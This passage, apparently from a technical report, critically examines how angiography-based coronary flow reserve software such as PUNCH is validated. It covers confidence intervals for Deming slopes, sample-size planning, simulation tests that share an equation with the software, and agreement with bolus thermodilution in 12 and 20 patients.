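A common approximation for the standard error of the Deming slope uses the slope, Pearson's r and the number of patients:

standard error = slope × √((1 − r²) ÷ (r²(n − 2)))

For the twelve invented patients, the slope is 0.77 and r is 0.92, so the standard error of the slope is 0.106. Fitting the line uses two degrees of freedom, which makes the t-value 2.23 and the 95% confidence interval for the slope 0.53 to 1.00. The software might therefore compress the range of CFR by almost half or not at all.

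*Bootstrap in Errors-in-Variables Regressions Applied to Methods Comparison Studies* (Francq, 2014) compared this kind of formula with several alternatives in simulated samples of 10 and 50. The exact interval for the slope had the best coverage. The jackknife, which refits the line with each patient left out in turn and estimates the standard error from the variation between the fits, gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples. Programs also differ in how many degrees of freedom they use with the jackknife, according to the software company NCSS's manual for Deming regression.

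| Method | 95% confidence interval for the slope |
|---|---|
| Approximate formula | 0.53 to 1.00 |
| Exact | 0.55 to 1.04 |
| Jackknife, with a multiplier of 1.96 | 0.54 to 0.99 |
| Jackknife, with a t-value of 2.23 | 0.51 to 1.02 |

The proportional bias is significant under only one of the four methods. A researcher who tried all four could choose which result to report, and a reader should not make much of whether an interval this wide just includes or just excludes 1.

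All four assume that δ is correct. If researchers estimated δ from two readings with each method in the same 12 patients, the true ratio could still be 3.3 times higher or lower than the estimate. Over that range, the slope for these data would vary only from 0.74 to 0.81, so sampling error matters far more here than error in δ.

For Spearman's ρ, a symmetrical interval would make no sense, because ρ cannot exceed 1. The usual solution is to stretch the scale with Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ)), calculate the interval there and convert the ends back. Bonett and Wright's formula gives the standard error on the stretched scale:

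standard error of z = √((1 + ρ² ÷ 2) ÷ (n − 3))

With ρ = 0.89 and 12 patients, Fisher's z is 1.41 with a standard error of 0.39. The 95% interval for z is 0.64 to 2.18, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.57 to 0.97. The software ranks patients better than chance, as the p-value had already shown, but the ranking could be anywhere from mediocre to nearly perfect. With the same ρ in 100 patients, the interval would be 0.83 to 0.93.

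### How many patients would be enough

Bland (2004), in *How can I decide the sample size for a study of agreement*, suggests deciding how precisely to estimate the limits and working backwards. He simplifies the standard error of a limit to √(3s² ÷ n), so a half-width of w requires:

n = 3 × (1.96 × s ÷ w)²

He uses 12 as his example of a small sample. With 12 patients, the interval extends about one standard deviation on either side of each limit, which he calls "pretty big". He usually recommends 100 patients and considers 200 better still. By the formula, locating the CFR software's limits to within 0.2 would take 63 patients with the invented standard deviation of 0.467, or 289 if it is 1.0, as it would be against bolus readings.

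An interval's width also varies from study to study, so a particular study planned with this formula may miss its target width. Shieh calculated how many patients are needed for an interval half a standard deviation wide from end to end. (His text gives the width as 0.7, but his numbers correspond to 0.5.) Meeting the target on average requires 183 patients, and a 90% chance of meeting it in a particular study requires 207.

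*Sample Size for Assessing Agreement between Two Methods of Measurement* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2016) calculates how many patients a study needs to have a good chance, usually 80%, of concluding that two methods agree when they do, instead of how many it needs to reach a given confidence interval width. Researchers choose the largest acceptable difference in advance and conclude that the methods agree only if the confidence intervals of both limits of agreement lie entirely within that margin. The number of patients depends on the margin and the bias, both in standard deviations of the differences.

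| Acceptable difference, in standard deviations | No bias | Bias of 0.2 standard deviations | Bias of 0.4 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 19,152 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 2.5 | 110 | 203 | 1,174 |
| 3.0 | 33 | 39 | 60 |

The required sample size rises steeply as the true limits of agreement approach the margin. With a margin of 2.0 standard deviations and true limits of ±1.96, it takes thousands of patients to show that the limits fall within the margin. Small samples are enough only when the margin is wide. Against bolus readings, a margin of three standard deviations would allow CFR differences of about 3, which is too large for clinical use. Against continuous thermodilution, software with an error of 0.3 and no bias would need 110 patients to show agreement within about 1.1.

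Lu and colleagues' method requires an estimate of the standard deviation, and the sample size it gives is very sensitive to that estimate. In their worked example, two laboratory instruments measured a protein used in testing for prostate cancer. A preliminary experiment gave a mean difference of 0.001167 and a standard deviation of 0.001129. With a margin of 0.004, the method gave a sample size of 83. If the true standard deviation were 20% larger, the study would need about 1,300. The method also relies on the usual assumptions of Bland-Altman analysis, which are doubtful for CFR.

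Neither approach gives the sample size needed to detect a slope that differs from 1. Kristian Linnet published formulas for this in 1999, and NCSS describes them in the manual for its sample-size program. The researcher decides what slope would matter and how likely the study should be to detect it. In one example, a laboratory test has values from 3 to 6 and a random error of 2%, and the researchers measure every sample twice by each method. Detecting a slope of 1.058 with 90% probability takes 36 samples, and detecting a slope of 1.02 takes 286.

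Catheter measurements of CFR are much noisier than this. If the software and continuous thermodilution each have an error of 0.3, and true CFR has a standard deviation of 1.0, the same reasoning gives about 190 patients to detect a proportional bias of 10% from single readings. A study of twelve patients would have about a one in ten chance of detecting it. With bolus thermodilution as the reference, the number needed rises above 1,000. The spread of true CFR among the patients matters as much as the noise, because halving its standard deviation quadruples the number needed.

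Published studies are usually smaller than these calculations suggest they should be. *A descriptive study of samples sizes used in agreement studies* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2022) found a median of 65 patients in 41 studies that used Bland-Altman analysis, and the smallest had 12. Some standards set minimum sample sizes for particular instruments.

### Problems that no formula repairs

A confidence interval describes what would happen if researchers kept drawing patients at random from the same population. In practice, a small validation study recruits whoever is available. Bland and Altman described the colleagues and relatives who tested their breath-flow meters as "in no way representative of any defined population". That sample was fine for demonstrating a calculation. A CFR study that includes only patients with clear films and straight arteries has a similar limitation, but it is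 harder to notice when the paper describes them simply as patients with chest pain.

Most small studies also come from one hospital, with one type of X-ray machine and a few doctors who inject the dye in much the same way. Suppose the software's bias varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.2. Even if one hospital measured its own bias perfectly, the bias elsewhere could differ by about 0.4 in either direction. This is more than the 0.30 sampling error in the 12 patients, and recruiting 1,000 patients at the same hospital would not reduce it. Ten patients from each of ten hospitals would be more informative than 100 from one.

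A group of 12 will also contain few patients near the treatment threshold, where errors can change treatment. Only two of the invented patients have a catheter CFR within 0.25 of the cut-off. Researchers who recruited six healthy volunteers and six patients with severe disease might find that the two methods classified everyone identically, but they would learn nothing about the people for whom doctors would need the test.

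Choices made after seeing the data do more damage in a small study because each patient has more influence on the result. Patients 9 and 12 have the largest differences. If the researchers looked at these two patients' films again and excluded both for poor image quality, the bias would shrink from −0.30 to −0.16 and no longer be significant, and the limits of agreement would narrow from −1.22 and 0.62 to −0.88 and 0.56. The image quality may really be poor, but the researchers would not have checked the films of patients whose readings agreed well as carefully. They could also improve the apparent agreement by choosing which heartbeat to analyse, which catheter reading to use or which cut-off to report, or by adjusting the software until it matches the 12 patients. Researchers can prevent this by fixing the software and the exclusion rules before anyone compares the readings.

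Selection continues when researchers decide what to publish. Suppose ten groups each test the same program in 12 patients, and only the group with the narrowest limits of agreement submits a paper. Its standard deviation will typically be about a third too small. A program with true limits of ±1.2 would appear to have limits of ±0.8, and the published confidence interval would not correct for the nine unpublished studies. If each group had tested 100 patients, the published standard deviation would be only about 11% too small. A favourable result from a small study therefore deserves more suspicion than the same result from a large one, even if both report their intervals honestly.

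### What a study of 12 is good for

Small studies are much better at revealing serious faults than at ruling them out. If the software had a bias as large as the standard deviation of the differences (0.47 in the example), 12 patients would show a significant bias about 88% of the time. For a bias half that size, the chance is about 35%. The halved readings have a bias of −1.50, with a confidence interval of −1.96 to −1.04, so 12 patients are enough to show that something is wrong.

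Common faults will probably also show up. A fault that affects a quarter of patients has a 97% chance of appearing at least once among 12, and one that affects a tenth has a 72% chance. A fault that affects one patient in 100 has only an 11% chance. Finding a common fault this early spares further patients an invasive test.

Twelve patients can be enough to distinguish between two methods if one is far more precise. Carkeet compared two instruments that measure the length of the eye in 37 children. The limits of agreement between repeated readings were about ±0.05 mm for one instrument and about −0.85 and 0.67 mm for the other. A difference that large would be obvious in a much smaller group.

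The most lasting result of a small study may be its standard deviation, which researchers can use to plan a larger study. Christensen and colleagues suggest taking the variances for a sample-size calculation from a pilot study. Based on the standard deviation of the invented patients, a study would need 63 patients to locate the limits to within 0.2. But the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 0.33 to 0.79, so the number needed could be anywhere from 32 to 182. A cautious researcher would plan for a standard deviation above the estimate and recalculate the sample size after measuring the first few dozen patients.

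## Tests on simulated images where the true value is known

A comparison in patients shows how much the software's measurements differ from those of a catheter, which has errors of its own. In a simulation, researchers choose the coronary flow reserve (CFR), compute the image it should produce and check whether the software recovers the chosen value, so any difference is the software's error. Thakur and colleagues tested PUNCH, their program for estimating CFR from angiograms, on 1,000 simulated cases.

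### From a film to a CFR with an interval

Thakur and colleagues first posted their paper on PUNCH in January 2026. PUNCH tracks points along the artery as the heart moves, filters out the background, and builds a kymograph, which is a picture of brightness against distance and time. Blood moving at 15 cm/s takes about half a second to cross 8 cm of artery, or eight frames at 15 frames per second. If the velocity triples at maximal flow, the edge of the dye crosses in fewer than three frames. A line drawn by hand along such a short edge would be crude, so PUNCH fits the whole kymograph.

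The equation it uses starts from two conservation laws, one for blood and one for dye. Combining them for an artery of cross-sectional area A gives:

∂I/∂t + u ∂I/∂s = D ∂²I/∂s² + (1/A) × ∂(AD)/∂s × ∂I/∂s

As before, I is brightness, u is velocity and D is the rate of spreading. Thakur and colleagues drop the last term. They estimate that flow moves dye about 4,000 times more effectively than spreading does, so spreading matters only at the front and back edges of the dye, where brightness changes much more steeply than A or D. This leaves the equation given earlier, ∂I/∂t + u ∂I/∂s = D ∂²I/∂s².

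For each film, three small neural networks represent I, u and D. The velocity can vary along the artery but not over time, so it is an average over several heartbeats. PUNCH adjusts the networks for both films together, over 10,000 rounds, to minimise:

mismatch with the films + violation of the equation + λ × KL

The last term, KL, controls the uncertainty. Besides distance and time, the networks take a random input, z. PUNCH fits a mean and a spread for z in each patient, and KL measures how far this distribution is from a preset one, the prior. After the fit, PUNCH draws 100 values of z and calculates a CFR from each. The estimate is the average of these CFRs, and the stated interval covers the middle 95% of them. Both films share the same z, so a poor film at rest can widen the interval for CFR even if the other film is good. The whole analysis takes about three minutes on one graphics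 processor.

A random input generally makes the films harder to fit, so without the KL term the fit would tend to shrink the spread of z, and therefore the interval, towards zero. A wide prior and a large λ counteract this shrinkage. The developers choose both, so the width of the interval depends on their choices as well as on the patient's images.

### A thousand cases with known answers

For each simulated case, Thakur and colleagues randomly chose a velocity profile and a value of D, then solved the same equation with a conventional numerical method. Average resting velocities were 10 to 20 cm/s in most cases and 20 to 40 cm/s in a quarter of them. They multiplied the resting velocity by a CFR of 1.5 to 4.0, or 1.0 to 2.0 in the cases meant to represent disease. They also varied artery length and injection timing, then degraded the images with random noise, blur, uneven brightness, vertical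 bands, patches of missing dye and a lower frame rate.

PUNCH recovered the velocities well, with an R² of 0.978 at rest and 0.993 at maximal flow. The higher value partly reflects the wider range of velocities at maximal flow, since R², like correlation, depends on range.

For CFR, Thakur and colleagues tried nine combinations of the prior's standard deviation and λ, five of which are shown in the table. Coverage is the share of cases in which the stated 95% interval contained the true CFR.

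| Prior standard deviation | λ | Coverage | Average absolute error | Deming slope | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2 (chosen)** | **0.001** | **67%** | **0.035** | **0.977** | **−0.028** |
| 5 | 0.001 | 75% | 0.047 | 0.965 | −0.036 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 84% | 0.046 | 0.965 | −0.041 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 84% | 0.074 | 0.940 | −0.066 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 87% | 0.092 | 0.925 | −0.085 |

They chose the settings in the first row for use in patients. The Deming line for those settings has an intercept of 0.026 and predicts a reading of 3.93 for a true CFR of 4.0. The slope was 0.96 to 0.98 in the better-performing settings and fell to 0.925 with the strongest penalty. A heavier penalty therefore compresses the range of CFR somewhat, even though PUNCH does not learn from other patients.

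These errors are much smaller than the catheter's. A single bolus reading has a typical error of about 0.96, so a study in patients would need roughly 9,000 readings for an 80% chance of detecting a bias of −0.028. Such a study also couldn't test intervals this narrow, because even if PUNCH were exactly right, an interval reaching 0.04 on either side of its estimate would contain the bolus reading only about 3% of the time.

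Simulation also lets researchers change one condition at a time. When Thakur and colleagues lowered the frame rate from 15 to 10 frames per second, the average error with their chosen settings rose from 0.034 to 0.084. They report that accuracy stayed largely stable at lower frame rates, but that is true with a prior standard deviation of 10, not with the chosen settings. Their patients' films ran at one of these two rates. An error of 0.084 is still small, and PUNCH's intervals about doubled in width, reflecting the loss of information.

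The test covers only part of the program because the simulated cases start as kymographs. It does not check for errors that occur when PUNCH follows the wrong vessel, loses the artery behind another one or misjudges the artery's length because it runs towards the camera. The simulated velocities may also be too high, since every simulated case averaged at least 10 cm/s, while Thakur and colleagues give about 4 cm/s as typical when they fit real films.

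### Intervals that miss a third of the time

A 95% interval should contain the true value in about 950 of 1,000 cases. With the chosen settings, PUNCH's intervals contained it in 671, far too few to blame on chance. If the errors are normally distributed, 67% coverage means the intervals are about half as wide as they should be, or roughly one standard deviation on either side.

The chosen settings had the smallest average error of the nine combinations but also the lowest coverage. Raising the prior's standard deviation to 10 would have increased coverage from 67% to 84% and the average error by only 0.011. No doctor would notice a difference of 0.011 in CFR, but an interval that misses the true value a third of the time could mislead a doctor when a reading is close to the cut-off. Giving z two dimensions instead of one raised coverage to 80% with a similar loss of accuracy. The combination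 closest to 95% coverage reached 87%.

Researchers could widen the intervals by a fixed factor, chosen so that 95% of them contain the true value in simulated cases, then check the factor on new cases. This would correct only for the kinds of error in the simulation. Drawing different values of z shows how the answer varies when the image is ambiguous, but every draw obeys the same equation, so the interval does not widen to account for errors in that equation.

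### The correlation of 0.997

The abstract of the paper's first version gave a different impression of these intervals, reporting a Pearson correlation of 0.997 and a Spearman correlation of 0.998 between PUNCH's stated uncertainty and its actual error. The later version, which has more patients, gives these values only in a figure caption.

According to the caption, Thakur and colleagues compared the standard deviation of the sampled CFR values with the absolute difference between the estimated and true CFR in each of the 1,000 cases. A correlation of 0.997 is implausibly high for that comparison. If a program's stated uncertainty is correctly 0.1 for many patients, its error will still be 0.01 in some and 0.2 in others, because uncertainty describes the spread of errors, not the size of each one. Pernot (2024) explains in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference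 values* that the correlation therefore cannot be expected to reach 1, even when the stated uncertainties are correct.

If the errors are normally distributed and the stated uncertainties are exactly right, the expected Pearson correlation is:

r = 0.80c ÷ √(0.36 + c²)

Here, c is the standard deviation of the stated uncertainties divided by their mean. The correlation is 0.51 when c is 0.5 and 0.68 when c is 1, and it never exceeds 0.80. A correlation of 0.997 would require the stated uncertainty to determine each error almost completely.

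It is also hard to reconcile with the coverage, since a third of the 95% intervals did not contain the true CFR. If all the cases lay on the figure's diagonal line, where uncertainty equals error, every true CFR would be exactly one standard deviation from the estimate, and nearly all the intervals would contain it.

One possible explanation is that the calculation used averages, such as the average error and average uncertainty at each noise level. Averaging removes most of the chance variation in individual errors, so the correlation between group averages can easily approach 1. But Thakur and colleagues describe no such grouping and have not released the simulated data or the code, which they call proprietary. Until someone can repeat the calculation, the coverage is the better guide to how much to trust the intervals.

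Pernot recommends against using this correlation alone to validate stated uncertainties. In nine published datasets, the correlation expected if the uncertainties were correct varied between datasets and depended on the assumed shape of the error distribution. He concludes that researchers can do little more than check that the correlation is positive.

### Networks trained on one simulated patient

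In *Assessing Coronary Microvascular Dysfunction using Angiography-based Data-driven Methods*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used simulation to train networks as well as test them. Brahmajee Nallamothu and Alberto Figueroa worked on both this study and PUNCH.

Researchers built a three-dimensional model of the coronary arteries from a CT scan of a 64-year-old woman and simulated both the blood flow and the spread of dye. By changing the resistance and elasticity of the small vessels and the timing of the injection, they produced 600 cases at maximal flow and 100 at rest. Each simulation took about 50 hours on 108 processor cores. They turned the results into artificial angiograms and counted the pixels that contained dye in each frame. Over time, this count rises as the dye arrives and falls as the blood washes it out.

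One network learned to estimate CFR from a pair of these curves. Another used the curve at maximal flow to estimate the index of microcirculatory resistance (IMR), the pressure beyond any narrowing multiplied by the transit time at maximal flow. Like a low CFR, a high IMR is a sign of small-vessel disease.

| Quantity | R² | Typical error | Typical stated uncertainty | Correlation between uncertainty and error |
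|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | 0.967 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| IMR | 0.989 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

The typical values are square roots of the mean squared error and variance that Yang and colleagues report. They got the variance by training five copies of each network and measuring how much the answers differed. The two columns would match if the stated uncertainties were right, but the CFR network was more than twice as accurate as its stated uncertainty implied, and the IMR network's uncertainty was about a third too small. The correlations are similar for both networks, so they don't show this difference. They are also much lower than PUNCH's 0.997, as expected when errors include chance.

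For CFR, Yang and colleagues tested the network on 598 pairs of curves, but they made these by combining only 60 simulations at maximal flow with 10 at rest, in nearly every possible way. The pairs are therefore not independent, which makes the test effectively smaller, and a single unusual resting simulation would affect about 60 of them.

All the training and test cases also had the same arteries, camera angle and injection rate, and every branch had the same degree of small-vessel disease. Yang and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and also that the images did not include heartbeat, breathing or table movement. They did not test the networks on real angiograms, so the R² of 0.967 shows only that the curves contain enough information to recover CFR in this simulated patient.

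### When the simulator and the software share an equation

PUNCH's simulated test has a more basic weakness, because the images were generated with the same equation that PUNCH uses to interpret them. Even if dye in real arteries followed a different equation, PUNCH would still recover the right velocity from the simulated images, so the test can't show whether the equation is true.

Researchers who infer hidden quantities from measurements use the term "inverse crime" for testing a method on data simulated with the same model the method uses. The mathematicians David Colton and Rainer Kress coined the term and warned that the simulator should have no connection to the method under test. *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, a review of a technique for imaging the body from electrical measurements, recommends an independent simulator, or at least one that uses a different and finer grid. Otherwise,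 the simulator and the method can share the same rounding and grid errors, which then cancel out.

Using different numerical methods for the simulator and the model avoids shared numerical errors, but both may still assume the same physics. *AdjointFlow* (2026), a method for imaging objects from scattered waves, was trained on data from one numerical scheme and tested on data from less accurate ones, which differed by up to 10%. The underlying physics was the same throughout. Thakur and colleagues also used different numerical methods for the simulator and for PUNCH, but both relied on the same equation.

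Wirgin (2018), in *The inverse crime*, defends tests in which the simulator and the estimation method share an equation. His example is locating a flat mirror from the wave it reflects. Many mirror positions produce exactly the same reflection, so even with the correct equation, a measurement at a second frequency is needed to tell them apart. A test with a shared equation can reveal this kind of ambiguity. PUNCH passed such a test by separating velocity from spreading in a noisy picture, which it might have been unable to do. Wirgin also objects that a simulator with different physics is bound to produce errors in the estimate. Doctors need to know about those errors in PUNCH, because the physics of a real artery also differs from PUNCH's equation.

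There is reason to doubt the equation. Blood moves faster in the middle of an artery than near the wall, and dye mixes sideways too slowly to even this out. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of an explicit closure dispersion model for contrast-agent transport in arteries*, simulated this uneven flow in a tube and looked for the one-dimensional equation that best reproduced it. The classical formula for D greatly overestimated spreading, so the predicted dye reached the far end almost at once. PUNCH fits D to each film instead of using that formula, but the velocity in the best one-dimensional equation was also lower than the true average velocity, which could affect PUNCH.

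The equation's error cancels out of CFR only if it underestimates the resting and maximal velocities by the same percentage, and the formula that Wang and colleagues fitted suggests that the percentages might differ. For an artery 3 mm wide in which the velocity rises from 15 to 45 cm/s, the formula gives an apparent velocity of 62% of the true one at rest and 69% at maximal flow. A true CFR of 3.0 would then read as about 3.3. This is a rough illustration, because their simulated tube was 40 cm long, several times the length of the artery that PUNCH analyses. Still, an error of 0.3 is about nine times the average error in PUNCH's simulated test.

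The injection may also affect the apparent CFR. *Physics-Informed Learning for Time-Resolved Angiographic Contrast Agent Concentration Reconstruction* (2024) uses a simulator in which the injected dye adds to the flow in the artery. Thakur and colleagues' simulator leaves this out. In Yang and colleagues' reference patient, the left coronary arteries carried about 2.4 mL of blood per second at rest and 7.5 at maximal flow, and the dye entered at 1 mL per second. If all of it added to the flow, the apparent CFR would fall from 3.1 to 2.5. The real effect is probably smaller, because some of the dye replaces blood that would have entered anyway, but it would still lower the apparent CFR because it would raise resting flow by a larger percentage than maximal flow.

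Yang and colleagues' three-dimensional simulations could test several of these concerns at once. They include uneven flow across the artery, a pulse with each heartbeat, and branches that carry dye away. Because the true flow is known, researchers could extract the dye pattern along the left anterior descending artery from the 700 existing simulations, give it to PUNCH, and compare the estimated velocities with the true ones.

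## A coronary flow measurement checked in 12 patients, then 20

After the simulated tests, Thakur and colleagues compared PUNCH with bolus thermodilution in patients, 12 in the first version of their paper and 20 in a later one. Doctors at the University of Michigan Health System had measured the patients' CFR for clinical reasons. The study was retrospective, so the catheter readings existed before PUNCH analysed the films.

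Each patient's two films came from the same camera angle. The reference was the usual bolus CFR, measured with three saline injections at rest and three at maximal flow.

### What changed between the versions

Every measure of agreement changed. The 95% confidence intervals in this table are not from the paper but were calculated with the same formulas used earlier for the 12 invented patients, assuming a correlation of 0.89 for the second slope.

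| Statistic (PUNCH against bolus) | 12 patients | 20 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | 0.76 (0.25 to 0.94) | 0.89 (0.70 to 0.96) |
| Deming slope | 1.01 (0.67 to 1.35) | 0.83 (0.62 to 1.04) |
| Deming intercept | −0.49 | 0.11 |
| Bias | −0.45 (−0.93 to 0.03) | −0.31 (−0.53 to −0.09) |
| Standard deviation of the differences | 0.75 (0.53 to 1.27) | 0.48 (0.37 to 0.70) |
| Lower limit of agreement | −1.91 (−2.75 to −1.07) | −1.25 (−1.64 to −0.86) |
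| Upper limit of agreement | 1.02 (0.18 to 1.86) | 0.63 (0.24 to 1.02) |
| Patients within 20% of the catheter | 9 of 12 (43% to 95%) | 10 of 20 (27% to 73%) |

The first version also reported a Pearson's r of 0.90, with a p-value of 0.000063. The confidence interval for r is 0.67 to 0.97, so the true correlation could be fairly modest despite the small p-value. Spearman's ρ was only 0.76 in the same patients, which suggests that one or two patients with very high CFR accounted for much of the linear correlation. The first version gave the bias as −0.48 in one paragraph and −0.45 in the next.

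The two Deming lines show different errors. In the 12 patients, PUNCH seemed to read about half a unit too low at every CFR, which adding a constant would fix. In the 20, it was nearly right at low values and increasingly too low as CFR rose. For a catheter CFR of 1.5, the first line predicts a PUNCH reading of 1.03 and the second predicts 1.36. The confidence intervals for the slopes overlap widely, so sampling error could explain the difference. Even so, a correction based on the first 12 patients would have been wrong for the next group.

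The limits of agreement narrowed by about a third between the first group and the second, mostly because the second group had lower CFR values, not because the software improved. A fitted line passes through both means, so the average catheter CFR can be calculated from the published lines and biases. It was about 3.3 in the 12 patients and 2.5 in the 20. The standard deviation of the differences was about 23% of the average in the first group and 19% in the second, so the scatter hardly changed relative to the size of the measurement. The share of patients whose software measurement was within 20% of the catheter value fell from three-quarters to half.

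That drop in average CFR is large. If the 20 patients include the original 12 with the same catheter readings, the other eight had an average CFR of roughly 1.2, and below 2 even after allowing for rounding in the published figures, so their flow could barely rise. Either the added patients were much sicker or the 20 don't include all of the original 12.

The later version of the program also used different software, LocoTrack instead of CoTracker, to follow points along the artery from frame to frame. If the developers made this change after seeing how the program's measurements in the first 12 patients compared with the catheter's, those patients no longer provide an independent test of the later version.

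### What the 20 patients establish

PUNCH probably reads lower than bolus thermodilution in patients like these. The interval for the bias only just included zero with 12 patients, but excludes it with 20.

The slope is less clear. The best estimate is 0.83, but the interval of 0.62 to 1.04 is consistent both with software that compresses the range of CFR by more than a third and with software that has no proportional bias. The data therefore don't establish that PUNCH underestimates high values, or that it has no proportional bias.

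If the line is right, it matters for diagnosis. PUNCH gives an average reading of 2.0 to patients whose catheter CFR is:

(2.0 − 0.11) ÷ 0.83 = 2.28

A patient who measures 2.1 by catheter would get about 1.85 from PUNCH, which would change the result from normal to abnormal at a cut-off of 2.0. At the other common cut-off, 2.5, the same happens to patients with catheter values between 2.5 and 2.88. PUNCH could have its own lower cut-off, about 1.77 to match a catheter value of 2.0, but 20 patients are too few to set one. Random scatter would still move patients across it in both directions.

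All 20 differences lay within the limits of agreement, as did all 12 in the first version. Thakur and colleagues presented the earlier result as part of the evidence for agreement, but limits calculated from the same patients almost always contain most of the differences. If the differences follow a normal distribution, all 20 will fall within the limits about 40% of the time, regardless of how accurate the software is.

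The paper's methods section lists two further checks, the concordance correlation coefficient and the share of catheter readings that fall inside PUNCH's 95% intervals, but the results section includes neither. The published figures imply a concordance coefficient of about 0.87 for the 12 patients and, if Pearson's r was close to ρ, about 0.84 for the 20. The missing coverage figure matters more, because only two-thirds of the 95% intervals contained the true CFR in the simulated cases.

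### Closer to the catheter than the catheter is to itself

The most surprising number in the later version is the standard deviation of 0.48, because it looks too small.

When Gallinoro and colleagues repeated bolus thermodilution in 102 patients, the first and second CFR readings correlated at only 0.50. PUNCH's readings correlated with bolus readings at 0.89. If a single bolus reading has an error of 0.96, as estimated from the Gallinoro study, the differences between even perfect software and bolus readings would have a standard deviation as low as 0.48 in fewer than 1 in 1,000 samples of 20 patients.

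Part of the answer may be that these patients had lower CFR. If the catheter's error is a constant percentage of the reading, it would be about 0.73 at a CFR of 2.5. Even if PUNCH added no error, a standard deviation of 0.48 would still turn up only once or twice in 100 samples.

Bolus readings may also have varied less in Michigan. *Coronary Microvascular Dysfunction and Vasospastic Angina* puts the method's variability at 15 to 20%, which is 0.4 to 0.5 at a CFR of 2.5. That would be barely compatible with PUNCH's results, and only if the software made almost no error. Thakur and colleagues quote a lower figure, a median standard deviation of about 12%, or 0.3.

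Real changes in a patient's flow from minute to minute can't explain much, even if the film and the saline injections measured it at the same moment. When Gallinoro and colleagues repeated continuous readings in the same way, the results differed with a standard deviation of only 0.45, which already includes any real change in flow.

The remaining explanations involve bias. Retrospective studies tend to keep patients with clear films and consistent catheter tracings, and agreement is best in those patients. Analysts who can see the catheter reading may also unintentionally redo the vessel outline more often when the computed value disagrees with it. There is no evidence that either happened here. A prospective study with fixed rules and catheter readings hidden from the analysts could rule out both.

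### Getting δ from six injections

The first version's published lines are consistent with a δ of 1, meaning equal errors in the two methods. The six saline injections per patient offer a better basis for choosing δ than assuming equal errors.

Suppose that a patient's transit times are 0.82, 0.90 and 0.98 seconds at rest and 0.27, 0.30 and 0.33 at maximal flow. The averages are 0.90 and 0.30, so CFR is 3.0. The standard error of each average is its standard deviation divided by √3, which comes to 5.1% at rest and 5.8% at maximal flow. For a ratio, percentage errors combine as squares:

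error of CFR = 3.0 × √(0.051² + 0.058²) = 0.23

Squaring this figure for every patient and taking the average gives the error variance of the reference, the bottom half of δ.

Thakur and colleagues already calculate something close to it. They list every way of drawing three readings with replacement from the three at rest, 27 in all, and do the same at maximal flow. Pairing them gives 27 × 27 = 729 possible CFRs per patient, and the standard deviation of these is their measure of the catheter's uncertainty. With three readings, this method gives a value about 18% too small, because it divides by three where the usual standard deviation divides by two, and multiplying by 1.22 corrects it.

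Estimating the numerator of δ, the variance of PUNCH's errors, would require repeat films, because the program's stated intervals are too narrow to use for this. Without repeat films, the slope can still be corrected using the reference's error alone.

The next table shows what different bolus errors would mean for the 20 patients. Its values are back-calculated from the published line, the limits of agreement and a correlation of 0.89, assuming that the published line used a δ of 1.

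| Assumed error of a bolus CFR | Implied error of PUNCH | δ | Deming slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.37 | 3.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.30 | 0.33 | 1.2 | 0.82 |
| 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.4 | 0.88 |
| 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

The slope stays below 1 in every row, and changing δ moves it by less than the sampling error of about ±0.2. The last row is the limit because a bolus error above 0.48, such as the 0.96 from Gallinoro's patients, would require PUNCH's errors to have a negative variance.

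The scatter among six injections can also be much smaller than the catheter's error. All six share one wire position, one dose of the drug and one operator, so an error from any of these sources is the same in every reading and adds no scatter. Doctors also throw out readings that disagree. In Gallinoro and colleagues' study, the software flagged any transit time more than 30% from the average, and 69% of patients needed extra injections. *Coronary Microvascular Dysfunction and Vasospastic Angina* describes a stricter rule, with less than 10% variation among the three accepted values. The error between complete repeats was nearer 30%, but if this rule means a range of 10%, the calculation above can never give an error of more than about 5% for CFR, however unreliable the method is.

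So the six injections give a lower bound on the catheter's error. Repeating the full set in even some of the patients, after moving and replacing the wire, would give a much more believable δ.

### Does bolus thermodilution read too high?

Thakur and colleagues suggest that PUNCH's readings are low partly because the reference method, bolus thermodilution, gives higher CFR values than continuous thermodilution. There is good evidence for that difference.

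Gallinoro and colleagues measured CFR in each patient by both methods, in random order. It averaged 3.29 by bolus and 2.63 by continuous infusion. *Comparison of bolus versus continuous thermodilution derived indices of microvascular dysfunction* (Fawaz, Marin and colleagues, 2024) covered 116 vessels in 96 patients after treatment to reopen or widen an artery. Bolus readings averaged 0.68 higher than continuous infusion readings. The gap widened at high values, where some bolus readings seemed impossibly high. At a cut-off of 2.0, the methods classified 35% of the vessels differently.

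Bolus readings are also higher than those from a Doppler wire, which measures the speed of blood with ultrasound. *Comparison of Doppler Flow Velocity and Thermodilution Derived Indexes of Coronary Physiology* reports an average CFR of 2.59 by thermodilution and 2.05 by Doppler in 250 vessels. The fitted line was:

thermodilution CFR = 1.04 × Doppler CFR + 0.50

Most diagnostic thresholds for CFR originally came from Doppler studies. On this line, a Doppler value of 2.0 corresponds to about 2.6 by thermodilution, which is one reason many doctors now use a cut-off of 2.5 with saline injections. PUNCH would need its own threshold for the same reason.

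The reason bolus readings are high is less certain. Gallinoro and colleagues think that injecting saline by hand into an artery with very low resistance speeds up the flow, which shortens the transit time. This would raise CFR only if the injection sped up maximal flow by a larger percentage than resting flow.

Random error also raises the average CFR, because the time at maximal flow is the denominator. If a patient has a resting time of 0.84 seconds and a true time at maximal flow of 0.28 seconds, the true CFR is 3.0. Readings of 0.20 and 0.36 seconds average to the correct 0.28, but they give CFRs of 4.2 and 2.3, which average 3.3. Errors as large as those in Gallinoro's repeated readings would raise the average CFR by about 5%, or 0.16. This increase is about a quarter of the gap between bolus and continuous infusion.

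It's also possible that continuous thermodilution reads too low, though neither study measured the true flow. The extra catheter could partly block the artery and limit maximal flow. In both studies, FFR was 0.04 to 0.05 lower during continuous infusion. A partial blockage would lower FFR, but so would a stronger response to the infusion. Gallinoro and colleagues saw no sign of a catheter effect in their patients but could not rule one out in narrower arteries.

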